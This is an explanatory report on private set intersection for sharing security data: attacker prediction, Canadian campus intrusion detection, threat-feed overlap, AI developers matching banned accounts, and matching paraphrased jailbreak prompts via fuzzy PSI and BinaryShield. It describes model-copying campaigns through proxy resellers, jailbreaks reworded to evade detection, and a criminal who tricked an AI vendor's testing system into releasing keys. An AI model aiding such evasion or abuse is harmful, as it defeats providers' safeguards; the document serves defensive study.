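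The table shows changes relative to each organisation working alone. The F1 score combines precision (the share of predicted addresses that do attack) with recall (the share of attackers that the system predicted), and a perfect system would score 1. Organisations working alone had an F1 score of 0.26.

| Method | Attacks predicted | False alarms | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central system that reads all logs | up to 99% more | 5- to 50-fold increase | at most 0.14 |
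| PSI between the top 3% of pairs | 13% more | 13% more | about 0.29 |
| PSI with each organisation's 5 closest partners | 27% more | 25% more | 0.27 |
| PSI within groups of about six | 44% more | 31% more | 0.30 |
| Groups that also share related attackers | 61% more | 355% more | 0.18 |

Pooling all the data nearly doubled the number of attacks predicted but produced an overwhelming number of false alarms. PSI kept false alarms down, but the gain was only 13%, compared with the original 105%. One likely reason is that Melis and colleagues left out the ten largest contributors, whose logs might have dominated the results. Choosing partners by the number of attackers they share tends to favour these large contributors, so much of the original gain may have come from a few organisations with very long logs.

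The group design looks better, but its average gain of 44% has a standard deviation of 421 percentage points, so a few organisations probably gained enormously while many gained little. A different way of forming groups gave a smaller but much steadier gain of 27%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. In overall accuracy the improvement was slight. The organisations in the 44% test scored 0.28 when working alone and 0.30 with PSI, and about four in five of their predictions were still wrong. (That figure is somewhat harsh, because an attacker that simply stayed quiet that day counts as a false alarm.)

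PSI also has a limit that applies whichever partners an organisation chooses. As Melis and colleagues point out, organisations that share only their common attackers can't learn about an attacker they have never seen. The last row of the table shows an attempt to get round this. Group members also used a separate private calculation to find which addresses tend to attack the same targets, then used one attacker to predict others. They caught more attacks but had more than four times as many false alarms.

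Computing time and data transfer were minor obstacles. Counting the overlap between two lists of 4,000 attacks took about two seconds on 2018 hardware, but an organisation comparing itself with 1,000 others needed 16 minutes and had to send a gigabyte of data. Melis and colleagues cut this to 58 milliseconds and 120 kilobytes by having every organisation scramble its entries with one shared key and send them to the coordinator. The coordinator must never obtain the key, which would let it read every list.

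### Detecting attacks on several institutions at once

CANARIE, which provides internet service to more than 700 Canadian research and education institutions, runs an intrusion detection programme with 106 of them. The programme uses a rule from earlier work by Zabarah and colleagues, which treats an outside address as malicious if it opens connections to at least a set number of institutions within a certain time. The rule catches 95% of attacks on multiple institutions (its recall).

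To apply the rule, CANARIE has to see which addresses contacted which institutions, so members send it their connection logs in plain form. The logs include harmless visitors, and institutions are reluctant to hand them over. Arpaci and colleagues designed a threshold PSI protocol that finds the same addresses without revealing the rest to anyone. Each institution enters every outside address that connected to it in the past hour, not a blacklist, and an address counts as suspicious only because enough institutions entered it.

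The protocol relies on secret sharing, a technique that Adi Shamir published in 1979. It splits a number into shares that reveal the number only when enough of them are combined. Here the number is always 0, and each institution makes one share for each address it holds.

Suppose the threshold is three. The institutions have a common key, which the central server doesn't know, and use it to turn each address into a curve that passes through zero. For one address the curve might be

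P(x) = 4x + 2x²

Institution 1 sends the server the value at x = 1, which is 6. Institution 2 sends the value at x = 2, which is 16, and institution 3 sends the value at x = 3, which is 30. From three points the server can calculate where such a curve stands at x = 0:

3 × 6 − 3 × 16 + 30 = 0

The server learns from the 0 that all three shares came from the same address. If institution 3 held a different address, with the curve x + 5x², it would send 48 and the server would get 18. The server can learn nothing from two shares alone, because some curve of this kind passes through zero and any two points. The real protocol keeps only remainders after division by 2⁶¹ − 1, which makes the shares look random and an accidental 0 very unlikely.

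The server still has to work out which shares belong together, because the shares are unlabeled. With 33 institutions and 144,045 addresses each, it would have to try about 16 billion billion combinations. Arpaci and colleagues avoid this by having each institution place its shares in a table, using the key to choose the slot. The same address goes to the same slot at every institution, so the server compares only shares in matching slots. Random numbers fill the empty slots. Sometimes two addresses are assigned to the same slot and one is left out, so each institution fills 20 tables with different arrangements, which brings the chance of missing a shared address below one in a trillion. About 47 billion combinations remain, which a large server can check in minutes.

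When the server finds a match, it tells the institutions involved which slots matched, and each looks up the address in its own records. The server learns which institutions have an address in common but not what the address is. This protection fails if any institution gives the server the key. A second version spreads the key among several holders and uses an OPRF, so the server learns nothing extra as long as one holder stays honest. Preparing the shares takes roughly ten times as long in this version.

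Arpaci and colleagues tested the protocol on logs from 54 institutions for 1 to 8 November 2023, running it on each hour's connections with a threshold of three. In an average hour, 33 institutions took part, the longest list had 144,045 addresses, and the server needed 170 seconds. The slowest run took 438 seconds, with 40 institutions and up to 220,011 addresses. The best earlier protocol would have needed several days to process an average hour's data.

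These times came from a server with 80 processor cores and cover only the search for matches. Preparing the shares is now the slower stage. Still, given these results, CANARIE could plausibly run the protocol every hour and stop collecting plain logs.

The test measured only speed, though, and the 95% recall comes from the earlier work on the rule. Recall also ignores false alarms, so a rule that flagged every address would score 100%. A harmless service that contacts many universities could pass the threshold. The rule is also slow, because it can't react until an attacker has contacted three institutions. Arpaci and colleagues cite a security firm's finding that over 40% of attacks on institutions spread to a second one within an hour, so some would reach several victims before the hourly run.

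An institution that the attacker hasn't reached yet learns nothing from the protocol, because the attacker's address isn't on its list. Arpaci and colleagues expect the institutions that find a match to share the address openly through an ordinary threat-sharing platform, so PSI is used only to pick out the few addresses worth sharing.

### How much do threat feeds overlap?

The Canadian rule works because attackers use the same addresses against several institutions. Lists of known threats overlap much less. Metcalf and Spring's *Blacklist Ecosystem Analysis* compared 86 blacklists from 2012 to 2014, partly by counting how many lists each indicator appeared on. *Domain generation and blacklists*, a 2018 set of slides from Carnegie Mellon University, describes the lack of overlap as well documented and attributes it to each list covering a particular topic and setting.

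*Reading the Tea Leaves*, by Li, Dunn and colleagues, examined 47 feeds of IP addresses between December 2017 and July 2018. Among addresses that scan the internet for weaknesses, 73% appeared in only one feed. The figure was 88% for addresses that try to guess passwords, and over 97% for each of the other categories, which included spam and malware. The feeds from 2016 showed the same pattern. Most entries in small feeds were often unique too, so those feeds were not simply subsets of large ones.

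Expensive feeds don't overlap much more. In *A different cup of TI?*, Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) compared two leading vendors in a market where subscriptions cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 attacker groups, yet their indicators for those groups overlapped by only 2.5% to 4% on average, depending on the type of indicator. Over five months of 2018, the vendors had 44 indicators in common, or 13% of one vendor's list and 1.3% of the other's. When both listed an indicator, the second did so about a month after the first, on average.

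Lists can overlap little even when they draw on the same group of attackers. If two companies each spot a random 2% of that group, only about 2% of the entries on either list will appear on the other. Li and colleagues found evidence of such thin coverage when they recorded scanning traffic sent to a block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses. They saw 20.7 million scanners in three months, and all the scanning feeds together listed fewer than 2% of them.

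If the two vendors had run PSI, they would have learned that they shared 44 indicators, but neither would have gained any new ones. A customer who wants to block more attackers would benefit more from buying both feeds, which would include the thousands of other entries that PSI is designed to hide.

A small overlap is less of a problem when a match changes how someone responds. An address that made one odd connection may not deserve a response, but an address that did so at three universities does. In the DShield experiments, a match also included the time of the latest attack.

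The overlap between blacklists also doesn't matter if only one party enters a blacklist. Suppose A enters known attackers and B enters every address that connected to it today. Each match may then tell B about an attacker it hadn't recognised. The benefit depends on how many of A's attackers also visit B, which could be many even if the blacklists have nothing in common. But input substitution then puts B's ordinary visitors at risk.

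Overlap can also be high among organisations that face similar attackers. On a typical day in the DShield data, most of the attackers that victims encountered also hit someone else. This is compatible with the low overlap figures for feeds, because DShield had hundreds of thousands of contributors and counted an attacker as shared if just one other victim reported it.

But a match is not always independent confirmation. Bouwman and colleagues deliberately chose free feeds that others often reuse, and found that one feed shared 83% of its entries with another. If B copied an entry from A, finding it on both lists adds no evidence. Both lists may also contain the same mistake. Li and colleagues found addresses belonging to GitHub, Dropbox and Bing in threat feeds, along with thousands belonging to networks that deliver content for many websites. Such addresses may be especially likely to turn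 up as matches because many organisations deal with them.

Evidence on how much sharing protects organisations is limited, even where they share freely. *Sharing Cyber Threat Intelligence*, by Jin, Kim and colleagues, notes that few empirical studies have examined how effective threat data is at mitigating attacks.

### The assumptions behind this use

Using PSI on blacklists and connection logs makes sense under five assumptions, which hold to different degrees even in cybersecurity.

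1. The same attacker value appears at several victims. This held well enough for the Canadian rule, because a small number of addresses launch a large share of attacks. It holds poorly between commercial threat feeds.

2. The values match exactly. An IP address looks the same in every log once the parties agree on a format. Melis and colleagues could even match neighbouring addresses by dropping the last of the four numbers before comparing. File records are more awkward, because feeds identify the same file with different hash functions. Li and colleagues could convert only 3 of the 267 entries in one small feed to a common format.

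3. The values last long enough to act on. The DShield predictions depend on recent attackers coming back within days, and the Canadian rule on their still being active after the hourly run.

4. A wrong block costs little. Predictions that are wrong four times out of five are tolerable only if the response is mild. Melis and colleagues had in mind measures such as closer inspection or a limit on traffic, and a visitor who runs into one may hardly notice.

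5. The sharers are fellow victims with legal cover. Canadian universities gain little from hurting one another, and Freudiger and colleagues assumed partners who would each benefit from the exchange. Privacy laws in the European Union, Canada and California treat IP addresses as personal information but, according to Arpaci and colleagues, make exceptions for cybersecurity where sharing is strictly necessary. The United States also passed a law in 2015 to protect companies that share indicators of cyberattacks.

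## Can developers match banned accounts without matching innocent users?

Developers could match some banned accounts exactly, but many of the matches would identify someone other than the abuser. A match is therefore a better reason to investigate an account than to close it. PSI can't show whether two identical entries refer to the same person, or whether that person did anything wrong.

### What the companies must agree on first

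PSI matches only identical entries, so both companies must write each identifier the same way before scrambling it. Gmail delivers mail for chen.wu, chenwu and chenwu+test to the same inbox. If Chen gives one version to developer A and another to developer B, PSI won't match them. The companies could agree to remove dots, plus signs and anything after a plus sign from usernames, but only for Gmail's own addresses. At another provider, chen.wu and chenwu may belong to different customers, so applying the rule everywhere would create false matches.

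Phone numbers are easier to match, because both companies can write them in international format with the country code and no spaces. Many companies never store payment card numbers, which makes cards harder to match. Their payment processor keeps the number and gives them a substitute code, which is often different for each merchant. Two developers could therefore charge the same card and have no shared value to compare, unless the processor helped them.

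The companies must also agree on what counts as a ban. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a total of 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. Anthropic's help page *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists grounds for a ban that include repeated violations of the usage policy, other breaches of the terms of service, and opening an account from an unsupported location. A student who signed up from an unsupported country could be on the same list as someone who broke into a government network. If A enters both, B can't tell from a match which kind of person it has found. The companies could compare only a few serious categories of ban, or they could attach the category to each entry and return it with the match, much as partners in the DShield experiments received the times and ports of attacks.

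Some bans are mistakes. In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of the number of appeals but only 0.4% of the number of bans. The true error rate is hard to estimate because people who run thousands of fake accounts have little reason to appeal, and some wrongly banned people won't appeal either.

Entries also go out of date. An internet provider may assign an IP address to a different household within days, and US phone companies can give a disconnected number to a new customer after 45 days. A number that Chen used for abuse last year may belong to Dana now. For IP addresses, the developers could include the date in each entry, so that PSI finds a match only if both saw the address on the same day. For phone numbers and cards, they could delete entries after an agreed period. Developer A would also need a way to tell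 developer B about a ban it has reversed, because removing the entry from the next comparison doesn't undo what B did after the last one.

### What would have matched in known campaigns

In its February post on copying campaigns, Anthropic described about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The labs got access through commercial proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell access to several companies' models. The email addresses on such accounts would probably not appear in another developer's records, but a payment card or proxy server might, because the reseller needs accounts with other developers too.

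The table applies the same reasoning to cases from Anthropic's September report. The last two columns are inferences from its descriptions.

| Case | Accounts | What could recur at another developer | Whom a match would point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's copying campaign | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools | Residential proxy addresses, but probably not the disposable emails or virtual cards | Households whose connections carried the traffic |
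| Moonshot passing its customers' requests to Claude | 5,380 | Servers and payment methods of the proxy service | The proxy service |
| Fake-news operator in Bangladesh | 29 | A phone number or card, if the operator reused one | The operator |
| Relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers | 1 | Login proxies that a banned account farm also used | The reseller and all its customers |
| Hacker using stolen API keys | The victims' own | The victims' emails and cards | The victims |

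The Chinese lab Zhipu used two developers' models for one project. It launched a copying attack on another leading US lab's top model and used Claude to grade that model's answers. PSI would have connected the accounts only if Zhipu paid for them the same way or sent the traffic through the same servers.

MiniMax might have been easier to catch. It set up a shell company that resold access only to Anthropic and OpenAI models. Such a business presumably needs accounts with both developers, so a payment card or server used for both could expose it.

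With most resellers, a match would identify the reseller rather than its customers. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If a developer found the payment card for one of those shared accounts on another company's list, it would learn about the reseller, but not which of the three labs had sent a particular request. The match might justify closing the reseller's accounts, but not blaming everyone who had bought access through them.

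Sellers also exploit free trials. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), an investigation for the identity company Okta, found access on sale at 70% to 90% below the standard price. At one AI video company, bots made more than 105,000 sign-up attempts in a month from 251 IP addresses. At about 420 attempts per address, the addresses would be worth comparing even though many of the emails were disposable. Another seller, Poison Claude, had nearly 900 active users and relied on $100 bonus credits from Amazon's cloud service. The cloud company may hold the sign-up details for such accounts, in which case a comparison between AI developers alone would miss them.

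Other sellers steal real customers' accounts. Kirk examined data taken from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and found thousands of unexpired session tokens for technology and AI services. These codes keep a user logged in, so anyone who uses one looks to the developer like the account's owner.

Stolen access can produce a convincing match against the wrong party. Anthropic described a Russian-speaking criminal who tricked an AI vendor's testing system into handing over the vendor's keys for several AI providers, then used the keys for further attacks. If two of those providers had banned the vendor's accounts, the vendor's email and card would have appeared on both ban lists, and PSI would have reported a perfect match for the victim instead of the criminal.

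Even when a developer identifies the right group, some of the group's accounts may look harmless. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a team in Russia that was writing software for attack drones, but eight of the accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance work. If one developer puts all nine on its list, another may match an account whose records contain nothing suspicious.

Developers can also find abusers without comparing lists. OpenAI gave Anthropic a tip about repeat offending on its own platform. Anthropic then investigated and found an account producing Kenyan political tweets in batches of 50, written to look like spontaneous public opinion. Neither company has said what the tip contained, but it gave Anthropic's investigators a lead, which is also the most useful thing a match could provide.

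### How Lantern shares signals about child abuse

The nearest working precedent is Lantern, a programme in which technology companies and financial institutions share signals about online child sexual exploitation. Approved members can see the signals directly in a database that runs on a platform developed by Meta, rather than comparing them through PSI.

Lantern had 31 members by the end of 2025, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*. They shared 983,602 signals that year. About 575,000 were web addresses, 369,000 were hashes, and nearly 33,000 were keywords and prompts for generative AI. Only 6,941, or 0.7%, were pieces of account information.

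Members reported acting against about 31,500 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content, beyond anything the company that shared the signal had already done. A year earlier they had acted against 102,082 accounts, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. The fall is hard to interpret because companies report results voluntarily and keep changing how they track them. But the Tech Coalition also noted a decline in account signals. It now encourages members to share several signals about each offender, so that another company is more likely to find a match.

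In one case, Meta shared Discord usernames and web addresses linked to a 17-year-old in Brazil who appeared to have coerced girls into producing abuse material. Roblox used these details to find other accounts belonging to someone it had previously banned. The details also matched accounts that Roblox and Discord had already removed.

If two companies used PSI to compare only their ban lists, they would find only accounts that both had already banned. Such a match confirms an earlier decision and may give investigators a reason to look for related accounts, but it doesn't directly reveal an abuser who is still active. To find one, a company would have to enter its current customers, which would expose those customers to input substitution.

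A company must check a signal by hand before sharing it through Lantern. The recipient then investigates and acts only if it finds a violation of its own policies. Lantern has no automated enforcement. When the suspected offender is a child, members must take extra care to verify the case, and they share the signal only with the company directly concerned.

These reviews require trained staff, which small companies may not have. Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights before its launch, warned that companies need dedicated resources to use the programme effectively. BSR also said that legal pressure could lead members to act on signals automatically, even though the programme is voluntary.

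Meta and Microsoft, which both develop AI models, take part in Lantern. But social media companies supplied all 5,641 signals about AI-generated or AI-altered material in 2025, most commonly links to services that digitally undress people in photographs. The Tech Coalition planned to bring in more companies with AI products in 2026 and to start a working group for them. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) urges AI providers to join such programmes so they can learn from harmful prompts used on other platforms.

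Reviewing a match may be harder for an AI developer than for a Lantern member, which can usually recognise abuse material when it follows a link to it. An AI developer that looks into Chen's account might see only routine coding questions, as Anthropic did in eight of the nine accounts linked to the drone team. Some business customers also use services that don't retain their prompts, so the developer may have nothing to review. It must then decide whether another company's ban is enough on its own to justify acting.

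### Why most flags could be wrong

In an invented example, developer B has 100 million users, 10,000 of them abusers, and checks them all against other developers' ban lists. The check flags half of the abusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. That gives 5,000 correct flags and about 100,000 wrong ones, so fewer than 5% of flagged users are abusers.

PSI itself almost never matches two different values. Innocent users would be wrongly flagged because of shared connections, reassigned phone numbers, stolen accounts and mistaken bans. The real rate of wrong flags would depend on the identifier, and could be far below 0.1% for email addresses and far above it for IP addresses.

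Requiring a second signal can make a flagged user much more likely to be an abuser. In the example, there is one abuser for every 9,999 other users. An abuser is 500 times as likely as anyone else to be flagged (50% against 0.1%), so the odds that a flagged user is an abuser are 500 to 9,999, or about 1 to 20. If B also requires a second, independent signal of the same strength, the odds improve by another factor of 500, to about 25 to 1.

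| What B requires | Abusers flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One match | 5,000 | 99,990 | 4.8% |
| A match and an equally strong independent signal | 2,500 | 100 | 96% |
| A match and a weaker independent signal, which catches 80% of abusers and 1% of others | 4,000 | 1,000 | 80% |
| A match and a signal that catches half of abusers but also a fifth of those wrongly matched | 2,500 | 19,998 | 11% |

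The two signals in the last row often produce false matches together. Suppose Dana shares a flat with Chen, and they use the same internet connection and payment card. B finds that both her IP address and her card match A's list. Both matches have the same innocent explanation, so the second adds very little evidence to the first.

Bans by two other developers may not be independent either, because one may have copied the other, as happens with threat feeds. The companies could avoid this by entering only accounts they banned on their own evidence. A better second signal is what the person has done on B's service, because B can check that without relying on A.

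Requiring two signals also makes human review more practical. At ten minutes per flag, checking everyone with a single match would take about 17,500 hours, or about a year's work for ten people. Checking only those who match on two strong independent signals would take about 430 hours. But B would miss three-quarters of the abusers, up from half when one signal is enough.

### What a wrong match costs, and who can correct it

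A wrongly shared ban could do far more harm than the mild measures defenders take against a suspicious IP address. If Dana now has Chen's old phone number, she could lose access to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini in the same week. Someone who needs these tools for work could normally switch to a competitor after being banned by one developer, but a shared ban removes that option. Her colleagues might be affected too, because Anthropic can put a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity, even when a member's own account is in good standing.

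BSR raised similar objections to Lantern. Signals lose context when they pass between companies, which makes unjustified action more likely, and the harm may be greater when several platforms shut out the same person. When BSR later reviewed the addition of financial institutions, it started from the principle that access to financial services is a gateway to other rights. Most people need a bank account more than a chatbot, but the two become more comparable as more jobs depend on AI.

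Users already complain about how individual companies handle bans. No AI Lockout, an anonymous campaign, wants every appeal to get "a real review, a real reason, and a way back". It cites Anthropic's figures for the second half of 2025, when about 3% of appeals succeeded. The rate rose to 11% in the next half-year, which could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or got better at correcting them.

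PSI would make appeals harder. Normally the company that closed an account has the evidence and can look at it again. After a match, B knows only that Dana's phone number is on A's list. It can't tell her what A saw, and A may not know about the match, since PSI can give the result to only one side. Dana may not be able to appeal to A either. Anthropic's form, for example, requires users to log in with the banned account, which was never hers.

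The simplest solution is to follow Lantern and let B act only on what it finds on its own service. B's staff could then decide Dana's appeal without help from A. This would protect her well, but B would sometimes have to leave a dangerous user alone until it had evidence of its own.

If B wants to rely on A's evidence, A could attach a case number to each entry, and B would receive that number with the match. When Dana appeals, B could send the number to A and ask whether the record concerns her or the phone number's previous owner. A could answer without handing over its files, but it would learn that Dana is B's customer, so B should get her permission first. In disputed cases, an independent reviewer could examine both companies' evidence. No AI developers are publicly known to have set up such an arrangement.

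Dana also has to know that a match contributed to the decision, or she won't think to mention her new phone number. BSR warned that openness about Lantern could help malicious actors manipulate it. B could limit that risk by telling Dana that another company's record played a part and which type of identifier matched, without naming the company. If A finds that its ban was a mistake, it could put the entry on a separate list of reversed bans. Other developers could compare that list with the accounts they had flagged and correct their records.

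B could also respond to a match with something milder than a ban. Anthropic already requires some users to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse, and bans those who don't. A match on a reassigned phone number could trigger the same check. Dana could pass it in a few minutes, although an abuser with a borrowed identity might pass it too.

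## Can developers match jailbreak prompts that are worded differently?

Ordinary PSI can't match a reworded prompt, and the methods that can are much slower or reveal more. If one user types "Please translate this letter into French." and another leaves out the full stop, the two sentences get unrelated hashes and PSI finds no match. The companies could convert prompts to lowercase and strip punctuation and extra spaces before hashing, which would catch some copies that people paste from the same forum, but not a rewording such as "Could you put this letter into French?"

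To compare prompts by meaning, a developer first needs an embedding of each one, which is a list of numbers, often hundreds long, that a language model computes from the text. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Two developers can shorten each embedding to a fingerprint and compare the fingerprints with ordinary PSI, or they can use fuzzy PSI, a protocol that tests whether two entries are close rather than identical. Either way, both must use the same version of the same embedding model, because embeddings from different models aren't comparable.

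### Comparing fingerprints with ordinary PSI

Apple's withdrawn 2021 plan for detecting child abuse images combined a similarity fingerprint with PSI. A neural network turned each photo into a list of numbers, and a further step reduced the list to a 96-bit code called a NeuralHash. A resized or recompressed copy was supposed to get the same code as the original, so PSI only had to test whether two codes were equal. Under the plan, Apple could not view matching photos until an account had about 30 matches, and its staff would then check them.

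Within two weeks of the announcement, a developer had extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software and published it. Others then produced pairs of images that looked nothing alike but had the same fingerprint. A search of ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million photos, also found two pairs that matched by chance. Apple replied that the published version wasn't final and that a second, secret fingerprint on its servers would filter out false matches. Developers comparing prompts would need a similar second check, because a harmless prompt could share a fingerprint with a jailbreak.

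Text is harder to match this way than photos, because rewording a sentence can change its embedding much more than resizing changes a picture. If a paraphrase has a 25% chance of changing each bit in a fingerprint, independently of the others, the chance that 96 bits all stay the same is 0.75⁹⁶, or about one in a trillion.

The companies could instead cut each fingerprint into short pieces and count a match if any piece is the same. If a 768-bit fingerprint is cut into 48 pieces of 16 bits, the paraphrase has a 38% chance of sharing at least one piece with the original. Two unrelated prompts have about a 0.07% chance, so a search through 100,000 unrelated prompts would produce around 73 false matches. Short pieces are also easy to guess, because each has only 65,536 possible values. A dishonest company could enter every value for all 48 positions, about 3 million entries, and learn every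 piece on the other company's list.

*xDup* (Rausch, Chatel and Lueks, 2026) tested similarity hashing combined with exact PSI on the simpler problem of helping aid organisations find people who had registered twice, even if someone had misspelt a name or guessed a date of birth. On synthetic records, the combination found 86.5% of the duplicates, while measuring the distance between records found 99.4%.

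### How fuzzy PSI works

In fuzzy PSI, each entry is a point in space, and the companies agree on a distance δ within which two points match. If A holds the set W and B holds the set Q, A learns

{q ∈ Q : dist(q, w) ≤ δ for some w ∈ W}

This output can reveal more than an exact match would. In ordinary PSI, A already has every entry it gets back, but here A receives B's version, which may differ from its own.

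The simplest method compares every pair, which takes a trillion comparisons for two lists of a million entries. Faster protocols divide the space into a grid and compare only points in nearby cells. *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with cells 2δ wide, where δ is the largest distance that counts as a match. The region within δ of a point then touches at most two cells along each dimension. That means up to 4 cells in two dimensions, 256 in eight, and 2⁷⁶⁸ (about 10²³¹) in the 768 dimensions of a typical text embedding.

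Hao and colleagues took 8.5 seconds to compare lists of 65,536 points in four dimensions and 80 seconds in eight. In the eight-dimensional test, the two sides exchanged 1.6 gigabytes. *Fuzzy PSI from Symmetric Primitives with Exact Logarithmic Dependence on Distance Threshold* (2026) describes tests in only six and eight dimensions as high-dimensional.

Hao and colleagues also have a protocol without the 2ᵈ factor (d being the number of dimensions), which they tested in up to 64 dimensions. For 65,536 points in 64 dimensions, it took 28 seconds at the smallest threshold, δ. But the protocol requires any two points on the same list to be more than 2δ apart in every dimension. A list of jailbreaks will usually break this rule because it contains several versions of the same prompt. Even without such versions, fitting 65,536 points along each dimension at that spacing limits δ to about 1/131,000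 of the range. Two prompts would then match only if their embeddings were almost identical, so the protocol would miss paraphrases.

### Counting the bits that differ

Fingerprints made of bits don't need the grid, because the companies can count how many bits differ. Rausch and colleagues do this with oblivious transfer, which some fast PSI protocols also use and which lets one party choose between messages without the sender learning the choice. If the companies accept one differing bit, A's fingerprint 1011 matches B's 1001, because only the third bit differs.

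1. B picks a random number from 0 to 4 for each bit, say 2, 4, 1 and 3.
2. For each bit, B offers A that number and the number plus one. B arranges the offers so that A gets the original number if their bits agree and the larger one if they differ. A gets 2, 4, 2 and 3.
3. Each side adds up its numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 5. A's total is 11, which leaves 1, and B's is 10, which leaves 0. The difference between the remainders, 1, is the number of differing bits, but neither company knows both remainders.
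4. B writes down an answer for each remainder A might have, here "yes" for 0 and 1 and "no" for 2, 3 and 4. A uses another oblivious transfer to pick the answer for its own remainder and gets "yes".

A learns that the fingerprints are close but not how close, and B learns nothing. The method works for any set of fingerprints and any threshold, but it has to test every pair. Rausch and colleagues measured these times for 511-bit fingerprints on a fast connection, using one processor thread for each side:

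| A's fingerprints | B's fingerprints | Time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 131,072 | 2 seconds | 81 MiB |
| 1 | 1,048,576 | 16 seconds | 649 MiB |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 17 seconds | 649 MiB |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 4.5 minutes | 10.1 GiB |

At the same rate, comparing a million fingerprints with another million would take about 200 days and 700 terabytes of data. More processors would shorten the time but wouldn't reduce the data. Ordinary PSI compares lists of that length in about a second. Developers could still use the slower method to check one newly discovered jailbreak at a time against another company's records.

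Blass and Noubir's *Assumption-Free Fuzzy PSI via Predicate Encryption* reduced the data exchanged so that it grows only in proportion to the length of the lists. The receiving company still has to test every pair of fingerprints, and each test is slow. In the paper's largest main experiment, comparing two lists of 4,096 fingerprints took almost four days, even though each fingerprint had only 32 bits.

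Some faster protocols avoid testing every pair by making assumptions that don't suit paraphrases. Rausch and colleagues describe one that requires any two fingerprints either to match, which means differing in no more bits than a set threshold, or to differ in at least three times that many. In one test of Microsoft's *BinaryShield*, the best threshold was 276 bits. Fingerprints that didn't match would have to differ in at least 828 bits, but each fingerprint has only 768.

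Blass and Noubir note that most fuzzy PSI research assumes semi-honest parties. Input substitution may also be more effective in fuzzy PSI than in ordinary PSI, because one guess can match every prompt with a similar meaning. A company could therefore find out whether a rival knew about a jailbreak without having the exact text.

### How BinaryShield matches paraphrases

*BinaryShield* is much faster because it sends the fingerprint itself to every participating service, so it isn't a form of PSI. When a service flags a suspicious prompt, BinaryShield processes it in four steps.

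1. Software replaces names, account numbers and other personal details with placeholders such as [PERSON].
2. A language model computes an embedding of the remaining text, with 768 numbers in the main tests.
3. The system replaces each positive number with 1 and every other number with 0.
4. It flips each bit at random with probability 1/(e^α + 1), where α is the privacy budget per bit. A smaller budget means more noise.

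The other services fingerprint their own prompts the same way and count how many bits differ from the shared fingerprint. They treat a prompt as a match if the count is at or below a threshold, and report only how many matches they found. The shared record can also include unprotected details, such as the user's region and the tools the model used. A competitor might learn something about the business from these details.

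The tests started with real jailbreak prompts that other researchers had collected. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then replaced some words with synonyms or paraphrased the whole prompt. The tests compared BinaryShield with SimHash, an older fingerprinting method that captures wording better than meaning. Both methods matched the prompts almost perfectly when GPT-4o had replaced up to ten words. On full paraphrases, BinaryShield had an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.77 for SimHash.

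These results probably overstate how well BinaryShield would work between companies. Nobody rewrote prompts specifically to evade it, and all the services in its main design belong to one company. In a check on 500 prompts, a detector flagged 78% of the paraphrases and 80% of the originals. This suggests that the paraphrases still looked like attacks, but it doesn't show that they would still have got past a model's safeguards.

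The harmless examples were also easy because each paired two unrelated harmless prompts. The test therefore didn't show whether BinaryShield could distinguish a jailbreak from an innocent question on the same subject. An embedding reflects what a prompt asks for as well as how it tries to get it, so BinaryShield might miss the same trick applied to a different request and might match a jailbreak to a student's question about the same subject.

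Even so, the scores imply that about 8% of the harmless pairs matched. At that rate, comparing one jailbreak with 100,000 unrelated prompts would produce about 8,000 false matches. A stricter threshold would reduce them but miss more paraphrases.

A separate test mixed the paraphrases into real chatbot conversations, most of them harmless. In a log of 100,000 entries, the correct paraphrase was the closest match for 79.2% of the jailbreaks and among the five closest for 92.9%. Comparing the full embeddings without privacy protection gave 85.3% and 96.5%. Accuracy fell by only about two percentage points as the log grew from 10,000 to 100,000 entries. But every search had a correct answer in the log, so the test didn't measure whether a service can recognise when none of its prompts match, which it would need to do in practice.

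The results are still promising for a team that can review five candidates per jailbreak. Searching the 100,000 entries for 968 jailbreaks took 0.38 seconds, while searching with full embeddings took 14.5 seconds.

### How much privacy the noise provides

With a budget of 2 per bit, the chance of flipping a bit is 1/(e² + 1), or about 12%. That changes about 92 of the 768 bits. If two services fingerprint the same prompt, a bit differs when the noise flips it in one copy but not in the other:

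2 × 0.119 × 0.881 × 768 ≈ 161

Two unrelated prompts should differ in about half their bits, or 384. The threshold of 276 is roughly halfway between the two figures, so a paraphrase has some room to differ from the original. If the bits of unrelated prompts were independent, like coin tosses, a distance as low as 276 would practically never occur. But four harmless pairs matched at that threshold, which suggests that real prompts have more in common than this calculation assumes.

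The budget limits how much a single bit can reveal. Under differential privacy, a budget of ε means that no result can be more than e^ε times as likely for one input as for another. To get the worst case for a whole fingerprint, one adds up the budgets for all its bits:

768 × 2 = 1,536

A given fingerprint could therefore be up to e¹⁵³⁶, or about 10⁶⁶⁷, times as likely to come from one prompt as from another. A limit that high gives almost no protection. The factor reaches that limit only if the two prompts' fingerprints differ in every bit before noise is added, but even if they differ in half their bits, it is about 10³³³.

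| Budget per bit | Bits flipped | F1 on paraphrases | Worst-case budget for 768 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 0.65 | 192 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.80 | 768 |
| 1.5 | 18% | 0.90 | 1,152 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.94 | 1,536 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.95 | 2,304 |

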